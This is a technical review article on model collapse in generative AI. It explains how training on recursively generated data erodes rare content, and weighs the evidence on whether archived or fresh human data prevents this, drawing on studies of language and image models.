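# Model collapse and the loss of human input to AI systems

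## What model collapse is and what counts as human signal

Model collapse is the degradation of generative models, the kind of AI system that writes text or makes images, when each new model learns from the outputs of earlier ones. Rare content disappears first, and then overall variety declines. The problem drew attention because developers take much of their training data from the public web, which now holds a growing amount of AI-generated material. AI systems also get most of their information about the world, and nearly all of their information about what people want, from people. If that supply dwindles or fills up with machine output, the systems may come to act on a poorer picture of both. Whether the mathematics of model collapse supports this concern depends on how closely human input resembles the data that the formal results describe.

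A generative model is an estimate of a distribution, which gives a probability to every item that could occur, such as every sentence someone might write. Developers can't observe the distribution directly and have only a finite sample from it. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) write the sample as items $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from an unknown distribution $p_{data}$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until its own distribution $p_\theta$ is close to $p_{data}$. The model can then produce new items by drawing from $p_\theta$. A language model does this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. Items drawn from $p_\theta$ are synthetic data. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues point out in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) that these items are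 samples from an approximation, however good they look. Training on them compounds whatever errors the approximation has.

The tail of a distribution is its rare part: unusual facts, uncommon styles, tastes that few people share. Science News' *turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea* gives the example of a model that might become very good at describing furry cats and lose the information about hairless ones. Suppose that one cat description in a thousand concerns a hairless cat. A sample of 500 descriptions then has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no hairless cats, and therefore no evidence that they exist. A model that gets every hairless cat wrong and every other cat right is still right 99.9 per cent of the time, so its average score hardly shows the gap. For this reason, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate population risk, a model's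 expected error over all real data, from tail risk, its expected error on low-probability items only.

### The self-consuming loop

Model collapse requires a chain of models. Alemohammad and colleagues define a self-consuming loop as a sequence of models in which each one trains on data that include samples from its predecessors. Developers add synthetic data to the loop by accident when they scrape web pages that contain AI text, but they also do it on purpose. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers refine language models, reports that models now write training prompts, answer them, and judge and filter the answers. Self-consuming loops are therefore ordinary practice, and the existence of one does not by itself mean that anything degrades.

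Much depends on what developers do with the older data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, contrast two settings:

- In the **replace setting**, each generation trains only on the newest synthetic data, and developers discard everything earlier.
- In the **accumulate setting**, each generation trains on all earlier data, human and synthetic, plus the new synthetic batch.

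Suppose all batches are the same size and the first model trains only on human data. Under replacement, the tenth model trains on no human data. Under accumulation, it trains on one human batch and nine synthetic ones, so the human share falls to a tenth even though no human data has been removed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call their accumulate setting "in some sense, maximally pessimistic" because synthetic data are added without any control. People also add no new data in this setting after the first batch.

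That last feature matters for the argument about keeping people involved, because accumulation requires only that somebody stored what people once produced. Of these arrangements, only what Alemohammad and colleagues call the fresh data loop requires people to keep producing data, because it trains every generation on a newly drawn set of real data alongside the previous model's output.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" widely known with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They describe it as a degenerative process in which the data that models generate pollute the next generation's training set, and they distinguish two stages. In early model collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late model collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance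 to the original, often with much smaller variance, so its outputs hardly differ from one another. For example, a model that describes cats might first stop mentioning hairless ones and later describe more or less the same cat every time. The early stage leads to the late one because, as Xie and Hu put it, each round starts from a slightly thinner tail than the last. Definitions vary, though. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight across 28 publications, some of which count any rise in error as collapse and others only an error that grows without limit.

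Model collapse is sometimes confused with mode collapse and overfitting, neither of which requires a chain of models. In mode collapse, a model produces only a few of the kinds of output in its training data, which can happen even if it never trained on synthetic data. In overfitting, a model fits accidental details of its training examples and so performs worse on new ones.

### Text, choices and feedback

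Human signal is information that an AI system gets from people, about the world or about what people want. Much of it is text that people write for their own purposes, such as articles, forum posts and computer code. Language models learn from large amounts of this text in the first phase of training, before developers tune them to follow instructions.

People also supply signal through their choices. If someone asks a chatbot for five slogans and publishes one, anyone who later scrapes the page collects evidence of that person's preference, even though the chatbot wrote the words. *MONAL* (2024), a study of how large models consume their own output, emphasises this role of people as filters and transmitters of information. Feedback, by contrast, is a judgement that a person gives so that a system can learn from it, such as a rating, a correction or a decision about which of two answers is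 better.

These signals differ in how much information they can carry. A web page can contain a fact that no developer thought to ask about. A choice between two outputs yields at most one bit, and it can favour only what a model has already produced. If neither output mentions hairless cats, choosing between the two can't restore the model's lost information about them.

Preference training uses people's choices and feedback to change a model's behaviour. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear early account of how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and tuned GPT-3 to imitate these examples. Contractors then ranked several outputs for each of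 about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. Developers commonly fit such scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers an answer with score $r_1$ to one with score $r_2$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. Finally, the team tuned the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 further prompts without human judgements. Customers also contributed, since most of the prompts came from people using earlier versions of the system. Lambert describes today's preference data as a mixture of paid work and consumer usage.

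### The analogy and its assumptions

The argument from model collapse to human involvement treats this whole supply of text, choices and feedback as a sample from a distribution. Its statistical terms correspond to human input as follows.

| In the formal results | In human input to AI systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | What people know and want | How much detail people want in an answer |
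| Sample | Recorded human activity | Web pages, choices among outputs, rankings by contractors |
| Synthetic data | AI text and AI judgements | A chatbot's article; a model's verdict on two answers |
| Lost tail | Lost minority knowledge and preferences | A dialect expression; a wish that few users share |

Some researchers already move from claims about models to claims about society. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites recent theoretical work in which model collapse leads to "knowledge collapse", a continuous narrowing of ideas in society. *Technohybridism* (2026) separates the closed technical loop of model training from an open social loop, in which machine-made language persists in a community only after people or institutions have selected it. The loops connect because the language that persists later becomes training data, but the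 social loop can also run without any retraining. A community's language could therefore become more uniform while its models stay the same. That would be homogenisation, a loss of variety across people or models even where each single output is good, and the theorems about training do not cover it.

The bottom row of the table also needs care, because a minority need not be a tail. Shumailov and colleagues note that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups, so losing the tail can be a question of fairness. But larger minorities can lose out too. Suppose that 60 per cent of contractors prefer short answers and 40 per cent prefer long ones. A reward model fitted to their comparisons gives short answers a modest lead, and a system tuned only to maximise that score will write short answers every time. In practice developers restrain the tuning, but a large minority can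 still lose out in a single generation, without a feedback loop or synthetic training text. Lambert lists whether developers should treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as a signal among the field's open questions, and sampling theory does not settle it.

The formal results rest on two assumptions that are doubtful when the data come from people. The first is that the target distribution stays fixed. Shumailov and colleagues compare each generation with the distribution behind the original data, and argue that models lose information about it even when it does not shift. But what people know and want does shift. A complete archive of the web from 2020 would preserve the tail of the 2020 distribution but contain nothing about later events or changes of mind, so distance from the archive is not always an error. This strengthens the case for a continuing human supply beyond what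 the basic theorems support. The second assumption is that AI systems do not move the target, though they may. Lambert asks, for instance, how repeated labelling of preference data shifts the labellers' own preferences. If people come to like whatever the models produce, the distance between model and target shrinks, which would show up as an improvement on a measure of collapse.

The other assumption is that human samples are independent of the models. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines collapse by contrast with training on "independently-sampled real data". For images, Alemohammad and colleagues give photographs taken by a camera in a physical space as their example of real data. Text and judgements come from people, who may have been reading AI output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points to evidence that synthetic data have entered both web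 content and annotations from crowdworkers, which developers buy to get human judgement. AI-produced material in data that developers take to be human is contamination. Independence can fail even without contamination, since a person who writes unaided may have picked up phrasing or opinions from a chatbot. When that happens, fresh human data bring in less outside information than a fresh data loop presupposes.

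Researchers hold three positions on how much human data it takes to prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers must preserve access to the original data and keep obtaining new data that language models did not generate, and they expect records of genuine human interaction to become more valuable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that synthetic data don't cause runaway damage as long as they accumulate alongside the original human data, which suggests that an archive could be enough. However, according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. The third position is that a verifier, a check on outputs that is independent of the model that produced them, can replace fresh human data. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) took a similar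 approach, using a physics simulator instead of a person to correct synthetic human movements before the next round of training.

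## The case that AI systems cannot do without human data

Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers who collected web data before language models were widely used have a "first mover advantage", because it is unclear how anyone could track machine-written text at scale. Unless AI companies share what they know about the origin of text, newer models may become hard to train without that older data or direct access to data that people produce in large quantities. They therefore expect data about genuine human interactions with AI systems to become more valuable.

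The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, supports their conclusion. Suppose that one model trains on human data, each later model trains on the previous model's output, and nothing else enters the chain. The inequality implies that no step can add information about the original source, however large the models are. If the first model's output never mentions hairless cats, nothing in the chain gives later models evidence that they exist. But the inequality doesn't specify how quickly information is lost, and it applies only to closed chains. The case for human data therefore depends on the rate of loss and on whether anything besides new human data can restore what is lost.

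### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three errors that compound over the generations. The main one, statistical approximation error, arises because every training set is a finite sample, and it would vanish if samples were infinitely large. Functional expressivity error comes from the limits of what a model can represent. For example, a single bell curve can't match data with two peaks, even when the data are unlimited. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as a bias in the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. It can persist even when the data are unlimited and the model could represent them perfectly.

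These errors can offset each other as well as add up. A more flexible model may represent the true distribution better, but it can also reproduce accidental features of the sample, which then enter the next training set. Collapse can occur even with unlimited data. In a worked example, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fitted a density with a penalty on complexity, and the fitted density relied on fewer and fewer components over the generations.

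Developers can reduce each error without new human data, by generating larger samples, building more flexible models or improving the training procedure. But human data come from the source itself, so they pull a model back towards it whatever caused the drift, even if the developers haven't noticed that anything is wrong.

### Why rare items disappear first

Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse, even if every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training set. Suppose each model generates $M$ items and the next model is trained only on those. An item with probability $q$ is missing from the batch with probability $(1-q)^M$. For $M = 1{,}000$ and $q = 0.001$, the item is expected to appear once, but the chance that it is missing is about 37 per cent. A missing item gets a probability of zero in the next model, and no later model can generate it.

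An item that survives the first round will probably disappear later. Its share rises in some rounds and falls in others, with an average change of zero, until a single item makes up the whole distribution. Because the item's expected share stays at $q$, its share ends at one with probability $q$ and at zero with probability $1-q$, which here is 99.9 per cent. Shumailov and colleagues derive the same result by treating the sequence of models as a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before. Biologists call this process genetic drift, in which gene variants vanish from a small population by chance.

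Overall variety lasts much longer. One way to measure it is the chance that two random outputs differ. Two outputs of the new model copy the same training item with probability $1/M$, and otherwise they are two independent draws from the old model. The chance that they differ is therefore multiplied, on average, by $(1-1/M)$ each round. With $M = 1{,}000$ training items, it takes about 690 rounds to halve. After ten rounds, variety has fallen by only about 1 per cent, while an item that started at one in a thousand has about an 84 per cent chance of being gone, so a developer who tracked only overall variety would see little sign of the loss.

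The argument is weaker for text because language models do more than record how often each item appears. A neural network can produce "hairless cat" even if its training data contain the two words only separately, so an item that drops out of one batch may come back. Training sets are also far larger than a thousand items, so an item has to be rarer to be at risk of dropping out. But a fact that appears on one page in a billion is still rare in a sample of a billion pages.

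The calculation fits human feedback better, because the samples are small. If one user in a hundred had a certain preference and InstructGPT's 40 contractors were a random sample of users, there would be a 67 per cent chance that none of them had it. This loss can happen without a self-consuming loop. A developer who recruits a new group of people next year gets another chance to find the preference, so the loss becomes permanent only if models replace the people who give the feedback.

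### Why the variance shrinks and the mean wanders

Continuous distributions can collapse too. Suppose each model is a bell curve with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$. It generates $M$ numbers, and the next model uses their sample mean and sample variance as its own. Both estimates are unbiased, which means they are right on average. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance nevertheless tends to zero with probability one, and that the expected squared distance between the model and the original distribution grows without limit.

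The variance tends to zero because its errors multiply. Each round gives $\sigma_{n+1}^2 = Q_{n+1}\sigma_n^2$, where the random factor $Q_{n+1}$ averages one. In an exaggerated case, the factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. One round of each leaves 75 per cent of the variance, and ten rounds of each leave about 6 per cent. The variance shrinks towards zero in nearly every run, but its average over all possible runs stays at the starting value because a few runs with many large factors have a very large variance. With 1,000 samples a round, the factors stay close to one, so the typical variance takes about 700 rounds to halve.

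The mean wanders because its errors add up. The mean of each $M$-point sample differs from the previous mean by a random amount with variance $\sigma_n^2/M$, and the next model starts from that wrong value. No original data correct the error, so the mean takes a random walk. After $n$ rounds its expected squared error is about $n\sigma^2/M$, where $\sigma^2$ is the original variance. Shumailov and colleagues calculate that to keep the expected distance finite over an endless chain, developers would have to increase the sample size faster than linearly with the number of generations.

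In a typical run, the mean drifts less than this expected distance. The steps of the random walk get smaller as the variance shrinks, and in one dimension the mean almost always settles, typically at a distance from its starting point comparable to the original standard deviation. The distribution therefore usually ends up very narrow and centered in the wrong place. The average distance is infinite because of rare runs in which the variance grows.

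Other errors can cause collapse in far fewer than hundreds of rounds. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a variational autoencoder, a simple type of image model, on handwritten digits it had generated, the images looked like a mixture of all the digits by generation 20. By contrast, a mixture of two bell curves, with a thousand samples a round, was badly distorted by generation 50, but its variance did not become very small until generation 2,000. The difference suggests that the limits of the autoencoder and its training procedure caused much of the damage to the digits.

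### The OPT-125m experiment

For their main test on language, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with about 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with another 64. They fine-tuned the next generation on these continuations, which made up a new training set of the same size. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

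They measured performance by perplexity on real WikiText-2 articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model would be choosing at each step, so lower is better. It stood at 115 before any tuning and 34 after tuning on the real articles. The team compared two settings:

- **No original data kept.** Each model trained for five epochs, or passes through the data. The paper gives the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which, with a baseline of 34, presumably means a rise of that size.
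- **10 per cent kept.** Each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, for ten epochs. Performance deteriorated only slightly.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data because the number of epochs also changed, but the results suggest that a small amount of human text helps a lot.

Later generations produced more and more text that the first model rated as highly probable, as the theory predicts. But they also produced some text that the first model would practically never have written. By the ninth generation, the continuation of a prompt about the design of medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Errors had partly replaced true but unusual content, so a test that counted unusual outputs without checking them could record the errors as variety.

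Five-way beam search, the method that generated the text, probably accounts for a good deal of the decline. At each step it keeps the five most probable partial continuations, then returns the most probable one at the end. If a rare fact would continue a sentence one time in twenty, random sampling would include it about that often, but beam search may never include it. The discrete and Gaussian results assume random sampling, so the experiment combines the sampling error in those results with a deliberate cut to the tail of the distribution. The team did not repeat the experiment with random sampling to separate the two effects. They did penalise repetition to test whether repeated phrases caused the decline, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

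*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) tested many settings in image models and found that classifier-free guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, had the biggest effect on the speed of collapse. Stronger guidance usually makes the images less varied. Lowering the guidance slowed the collapse, but below a value of about 2.0, image quality worsened and collapse sped up again. If text models behave similarly, random sampling would have slowed the decline in OPT-125m without preventing it.

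The effect of the model's small size is harder to assess. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily replicate their experiments with larger models, but decided against it because of the carbon emissions. A small model makes larger approximation errors, which should hasten collapse, but Xie and Hu report that larger models tend to amplify it. Using a larger model could therefore either lessen or worsen collapse.

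The experiment may also understate what would happen in a closed loop. Even when the team kept no original training data, it prompted the models with real Wikipedia text in every generation. It also used real text to choose the model from which later generations started. Human data thus kept bringing the models back to the original topics.

### Image models and the demand for fresh data

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, made a stronger claim for human data. They named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed made from other cattle. According to *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026), they compared a fully synthetic loop with two loops that included real images. One reused a fixed set of real images every round, and the other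 added new ones. They also varied whether the sampling method sacrificed variety for quality.

Alemohammad and colleagues tracked precision, which measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images they cover. They concluded that without enough fresh real data in each generation, precision or recall would fall progressively, and that the damage became appreciable within a few generations. If a fixed set of real images is not enough, AI systems cannot rely on stored human work alone, and people have to keep making more.

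The claim soon became narrower. In their later 2024 paper on self-improving diffusion models, Alemohammad and colleagues accepted evidence that adding real data in every round, or accumulating older data, can stop the decline from continuing indefinitely. But they maintained that nobody had found a way to prevent degradation completely in a closed loop with only a fixed set of real data. In the loops that levelled off, later models did no better than the first. This supports the need for some outside information, but the paper counts an independent verifier as outside information too.

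Later experiments identified other ways that image models degrade, and some remedies that need no new images from people. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that diffusion models shift from generating new images to reproducing their training images, while the entropy of the training data, a measure of how spread out they are, falls with each round. Selecting training images to keep entropy high reduced the problem. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) found that using several models with different designs made repeated training more robust. Using more steps to produce each image also improved images at the tenth generation, although quality in ordinary use stopped improving after 50 steps.

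### How a missing tail flattens scaling

Developers use scaling laws to predict how much a model will improve with more data or more parameters. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines how these laws change when synthetic data enter the training set. The effect depends on the tail, meaning the rare material in the data, because most further improvement comes from rare material once a model has learned the common material.

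Suppose, as a toy example, that the $i$-th most common fact has a probability proportional to $1/i^2$, and that a model learns every fact that appears at least once in its training data. Its error is the probability that a new question concerns a fact it hasn't learned. Now suppose that the training data comes from an earlier model that produces only the 1,000 most common facts.

| Training examples | Error with the full tail | Error with the tail cut off |
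|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| 1 million | 0.069% | 0.079% |
| 100 million | 0.0069% | 0.061% |

Cutting the tail makes no visible difference when there is little data, so a small-scale test would not reveal the problem. At larger scales, a hundred times more data reduces the error tenfold if the tail is intact, but by less than a quarter if it is missing. However much synthetic text the developer adds, the error can't fall below 0.061 per cent, the combined probability of all the missing facts.

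*A Tale of Tails* reports several such effects, including a loss of scaling, scaling curves that shift with the number of generations, and the "un-learning" of skills. The team supported the theory with experiments on an arithmetic task and on text generation with Meta's language model Llama 2. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) later found that larger training sets can stop helping even when only one example in a thousand is synthetic. Other researchers have reported more favourable results for mixtures of real and synthetic data.

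By the scaling argument, human data is valuable because one new fact from the tail can be worth more than millions of further synthetic examples. But the extra error in the toy example is only about 0.05 percentage points, which matters a great deal for rare diseases and hardly at all for most conversations. If an old archive contains the missing facts, they also don't have to come from new human work.

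### What work from 2026 adds

The early theory mostly described closed loops that run forever. Studies from 2026 look more closely at loops that receive some real data every round. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, considered training sets in which a share $\alpha$ is fresh real data and the rest comes from the previous model. When the error in each round is small, the contribution of an error made $m$ generations ago shrinks by a factor of $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$. After ten generations, about 12 per cent of that contribution remains if a tenth of the data are fresh, and about a millionth remains if half are. New errors keep arriving, so the total error can't vanish unless the new errors become smaller over time.

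In their simulations with 10 per cent fresh data, the generated points gradually spread out instead of contracting to a spike, as late collapse is usually described. They spread moderately with 50 per cent fresh data and remained stable with 90 per cent over 20 generations. Low variance is therefore not a reliable sign of collapse for every type of model.

In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), the same three researchers show that diffusion models can drift even if they learn perfectly. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The last steps are numerically unstable, so developers stop slightly early, which leaves a trace of noise in the image. The next model learns that noise as part of the data and then adds its own. If fresh data makes up a constant share of each training set, the models converge to a mixture of increasingly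 blurred copies of the original distribution.

The blurring affects fine structure most. The researchers split the distribution into components of increasing degree, where low degrees describe broad features such as the mean and variance and high degrees describe fine detail. If a tenth of the data are fresh and the process stops at time 0.01 on their scale, their formula implies that a component of degree 2 keeps about 91 per cent of its strength and one of degree 20 about 49 per cent. The same blurring can merge two nearby peaks into one, much as two related dialects might become one average dialect.

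This result supports the concern about rare content more than the demand for human data. Fresh data reduce the drift, but no constant share below 100 per cent removes it. Developers can remove the compounding, at least in the idealised case, by changing the software to bring the stopping time closer to zero in each successive generation, while still adding the same share of fresh data.

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, show that rare content can disappear even when its category seems to keep its share of the output. They trained small image models on pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags making up 20 per cent of the real images. There were six rounds of training, each using 128 images. In one experiment, each round used 72 new real images and 56 from the previous model, with noise added to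 the code from which the model produced each image. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but typical bags, which the classifier recognised most confidently, had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. Without the added noise, they fell to 82 per cent.

The noise made some T-shirts look enough like bags for the classifier to count them, and it made typical bags less typical. These effects hid each other, so a developer who counted bags would have concluded that the rare category was safe. The same could happen with human input. A model might produce a steady amount of text that a classifier labels as a certain dialect, while the expressions its speakers use become scarce. A speaker of the dialect would be more likely to detect this than the classifier.

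Fresh data helped, but the models needed a lot of it. Zhang and colleagues counted a run as a failure if typical bags fell below half their original share. With the added noise, 35 per cent of runs failed when 72 of the 128 images in each round were fresh, and 8 per cent failed when 112 were. The team could also forecast such failures from experiments on single generations, with an average error of less than six percentage points for nine of the ten simple models tested on two-dimensional data. A developer might use such forecasts to decide how much real data to buy. These percentages don't apply to large language models, because chance alone removes a great deal when each round has only 128 examples, and because the image experiments with added noise covered a single pair of categories.

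## The case that an archive or a small share of human data is enough

In the replace setting, developers throw away all earlier data each time they train a model. The usual objection, in the words of IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, is that "nobody actually does that". Web pages from before chatbots still exist when a company trains its next model, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies have already collected them. If that old text is enough, model collapse is not a reason to keep people contributing.

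Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the objection in 2024 by comparing the replace and accumulate settings. They trained successive language models on text, diffusion models on the shapes of molecules and variational autoencoders on images. Performance on real test data worsened over the generations when synthetic data replaced the older data, but the models avoided this collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original data. For linear regression, the team also proved that estimation error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model, however many generations follow.

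### Why accumulated data limit the error

The ceiling comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a model has to learn one number, such as the average length of answer that people prefer, from $n$ human judgements. Its estimate has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single judgement. The model then generates $n$ synthetic judgements centred on its own estimate, and the next model averages all $2n$. The new batch has a random error as large as that of the first, but it makes up only half of the pool, so it adds a quarter as much variance. The third batch makes up a third of the pool and adds a ninth. After $G$ generations the error variance is

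$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{G^2}\right),$$

and the sum in brackets never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645. In the replace setting, each batch is the whole training set, so its error enters at full strength and the variance grows to $G\sigma^2/n$. After ten generations, replacement has multiplied the original variance by 10 and accumulation by 1.55.

*Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) showed that the same ceiling holds for a large class of statistical models when the batches are large. The class includes logistic regression, which resembles the top layer of many neural networks. By the paper's calculation, a developer who accumulates synthetic data forever ends up with a model about as accurate as one trained once on 61 per cent of the human data.

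This result is reassuring, but it doesn't show any benefit from synthetic data. In this model, the developer would do better to train once on the archive and ignore all later data. Dey and Donoho's experiments are consistent with this. When they repeatedly trained classifiers on features of small photographs, the test loss also rose under accumulation, though more slowly than under replacement.

Few developers can afford to train on all the accumulated data, so Dey and Donoho simulated training each model on a random sample of it, no larger than the original dataset. Over 100 generations the error seemed to level off above the $\pi^2/6$ ceiling, though they could not tell whether it had stopped rising or was still rising very slowly. For a simple average, if the arithmetic above also includes the error from each random sample, the variance levels off at just under three times its original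 value.

An archive can be a model as well as a set of documents. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* treats models as points in a network, with an arrow wherever one learns from another's output. A model that developers have stopped updating counts as a stable source, like human data. Collapse depends on whether a model learns from other models that have no path back to a stable source. A frozen model trained on human data could therefore stabilize many later models, although it would also pass on its errors.

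All these results concern average error. It is less clear what happens to the tail, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work that linked other kinds of collapse to whether data accumulate. As a toy case, suppose that an archive holds 1,000 descriptions of cats, one of them hairless, and that a model adds descriptions one at a time by copying the current frequencies in the pool. The hairless cat can't disappear, because the original description stays, but its share still drifts. On average the share remains one in a thousand, but it has a 39 per cent chance of settling below half of that and a 10 per cent chance of settling below a tenth of that.

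The outlook is worse if the method of generating text cuts off the tail, as beam search did in the OPT-125m experiment. No new examples of hairless cats are then added to the pool, and their share falls to one in 10,000 by the time the pool has grown tenfold. The archive preserves the information, but training on the pool gives it less and less weight.

### Eight definitions and the forecasts that go with them

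Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends on what collapse means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions and asked which of the feared outcomes were likely for large models trained on web data. They gave more weight to studies that better matched what they took to be real conditions: more computing power, larger and better datasets, synthetic data that accumulate alongside real data, and a falling share of real data.

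| What counts as collapse | Their forecast |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
| Average error rises at all | No separate forecast |
| Average error grows without limit | Will not happen |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | No separate forecast |
| More data bring smaller gains than before | May happen, details unknown |
| Whole types of content vanish or blur together | Will happen, extent and speed unknown |
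| Rare content vanishes | Will happen, extent and speed unknown |
| Models produce content with no basis in the real data | No separate forecast |

The forecasts are firmly optimistic only about average error. They also predict the loss of rare content, which matters most for minority knowledge and preferences.

Another argument is that total collapse would take far too long to matter. In a model that only copies frequencies, total collapse means that only one item is left, and the number of rounds this takes grows in proportion to the size of the training set. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed total collapse beginning. But rare items disappear long before total collapse, so this timescale is a poor guide to how soon they would be lost.

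These forecasts are informed judgements, since no formula determines how much weight to give a study for its realism. They also come from people involved in the favourable research. Schaeffer and his co-author Koyejo worked on the 2024 accumulation paper, as did Dey and Donoho. Later work by other groups has confirmed the central claim under certain conditions.

Different definitions of collapse explain at least one public disagreement. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator repeatedly while synthetic data accumulated. By the fifth round, its images were twice as far from real ones on a standard measure, and the distance then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the images had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulation avoids collapse, because the damage had stopped growing.

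The results of Shumailov and colleagues' language experiment are also disputed. By Schaeffer and colleagues' reading, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at between 12.5 and 50 per cent above the first model's. If that is right, the average error didn't keep growing even without accumulating data, and the strongest evidence of collapse was text that the original model would never have produced.

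### How much fresh human data a model needs

The accumulate setting assumes that people contribute nothing after the first batch. On the web, people keep writing while AI text accumulates, and developers often can't tell which is which. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) works out what happens under these conditions for a normal distribution in any number of dimensions.

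The process starts with a pool of human samples. In each round $t$, new samples join the pool. An expected share $h_t$ of them comes from people, and the current model generates the rest. The next model takes the mean and covariance of the entire pool as its own. Nobody labels the samples, so each one counts equally.

Let $w_t$ be the new batch's share of the whole pool. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the model converges to the true distribution if and only if

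$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} h_t w_t = \infty.$$

The reason is easiest to see for the mean. New synthetic samples are centred on the current estimate, so on average they don't change its error. New human samples are centred on the true mean, so each batch removes, on average, a fraction $h_t w_t$ of the existing error. The old error shrinks to zero if these fractions add up to infinity, but part of it remains forever if their sum is finite.

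When all batches are the same size, $w_t$ is roughly $1/t$, because each new batch is a smaller part of a growing pool. A constant human share then always suffices, even 1 per cent, since $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ grows without limit. The human share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough:

- **A share of about $1/\ln t$ suffices.** The sum of $1/(t\ln t)$ is infinite. After a million rounds, people still supply about 7 per cent of each batch.
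- **A share of about $1/\sqrt{t}$ does not.** The sum of $1/t^{3/2}$ is finite. After a million rounds, people supply 0.1 per cent of each batch.

In both cases the total amount of human data grows without limit. But with a share of $1/\sqrt{t}$, synthetic samples dilute the human ones too quickly for the model to reach the truth. If a developer could identify the human samples, a model trained on them alone would converge.

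Convergence can also be too slow to help. Turgeman and Tirer show that with a constant human share $h$ below one half, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $N^{-2h}$, where $N$ is the size of the pool. The pool has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/(2h)}$ to halve the error.

| Human share of each new batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the mean squared error |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | about 2 times |
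| 25% | 4 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 5% | about 1,000 times |
| 1% | about $10^{15}$ times |

When more than half the data are human, unlabelled synthetic data make the estimate worse by a constant factor but don't slow its improvement as the dataset grows. When only 1 per cent are human, the theorem still guarantees convergence, but an appreciable improvement would require a dataset $10^{15}$ times as large, which no web crawl will ever provide.

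Adding new data can increase error at first. Turgeman and Tirer's simulations began with 20 human samples and added ten samples a round. When 90 per cent of the new samples were synthetic, the mean squared error rose by 25 per cent before it fell. At 99 per cent synthetic, it rose by 62 per cent. A pool of a million samples, 90 per cent of them synthetic, contained about 100,000 human samples, but without labels to identify them, the pool was only about as informative as a hundred human samples alone.

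If people add nothing after the first batch, the error stays bounded but never vanishes. The mean squared error of the estimated mean stays between one and two times its starting value, and in the simulations it ended up 74 per cent higher. The expected variance is also slightly too small but doesn't shrink to zero. An archive therefore stops the error from growing without limit, as its defenders claim, but it can't correct its own sampling errors.

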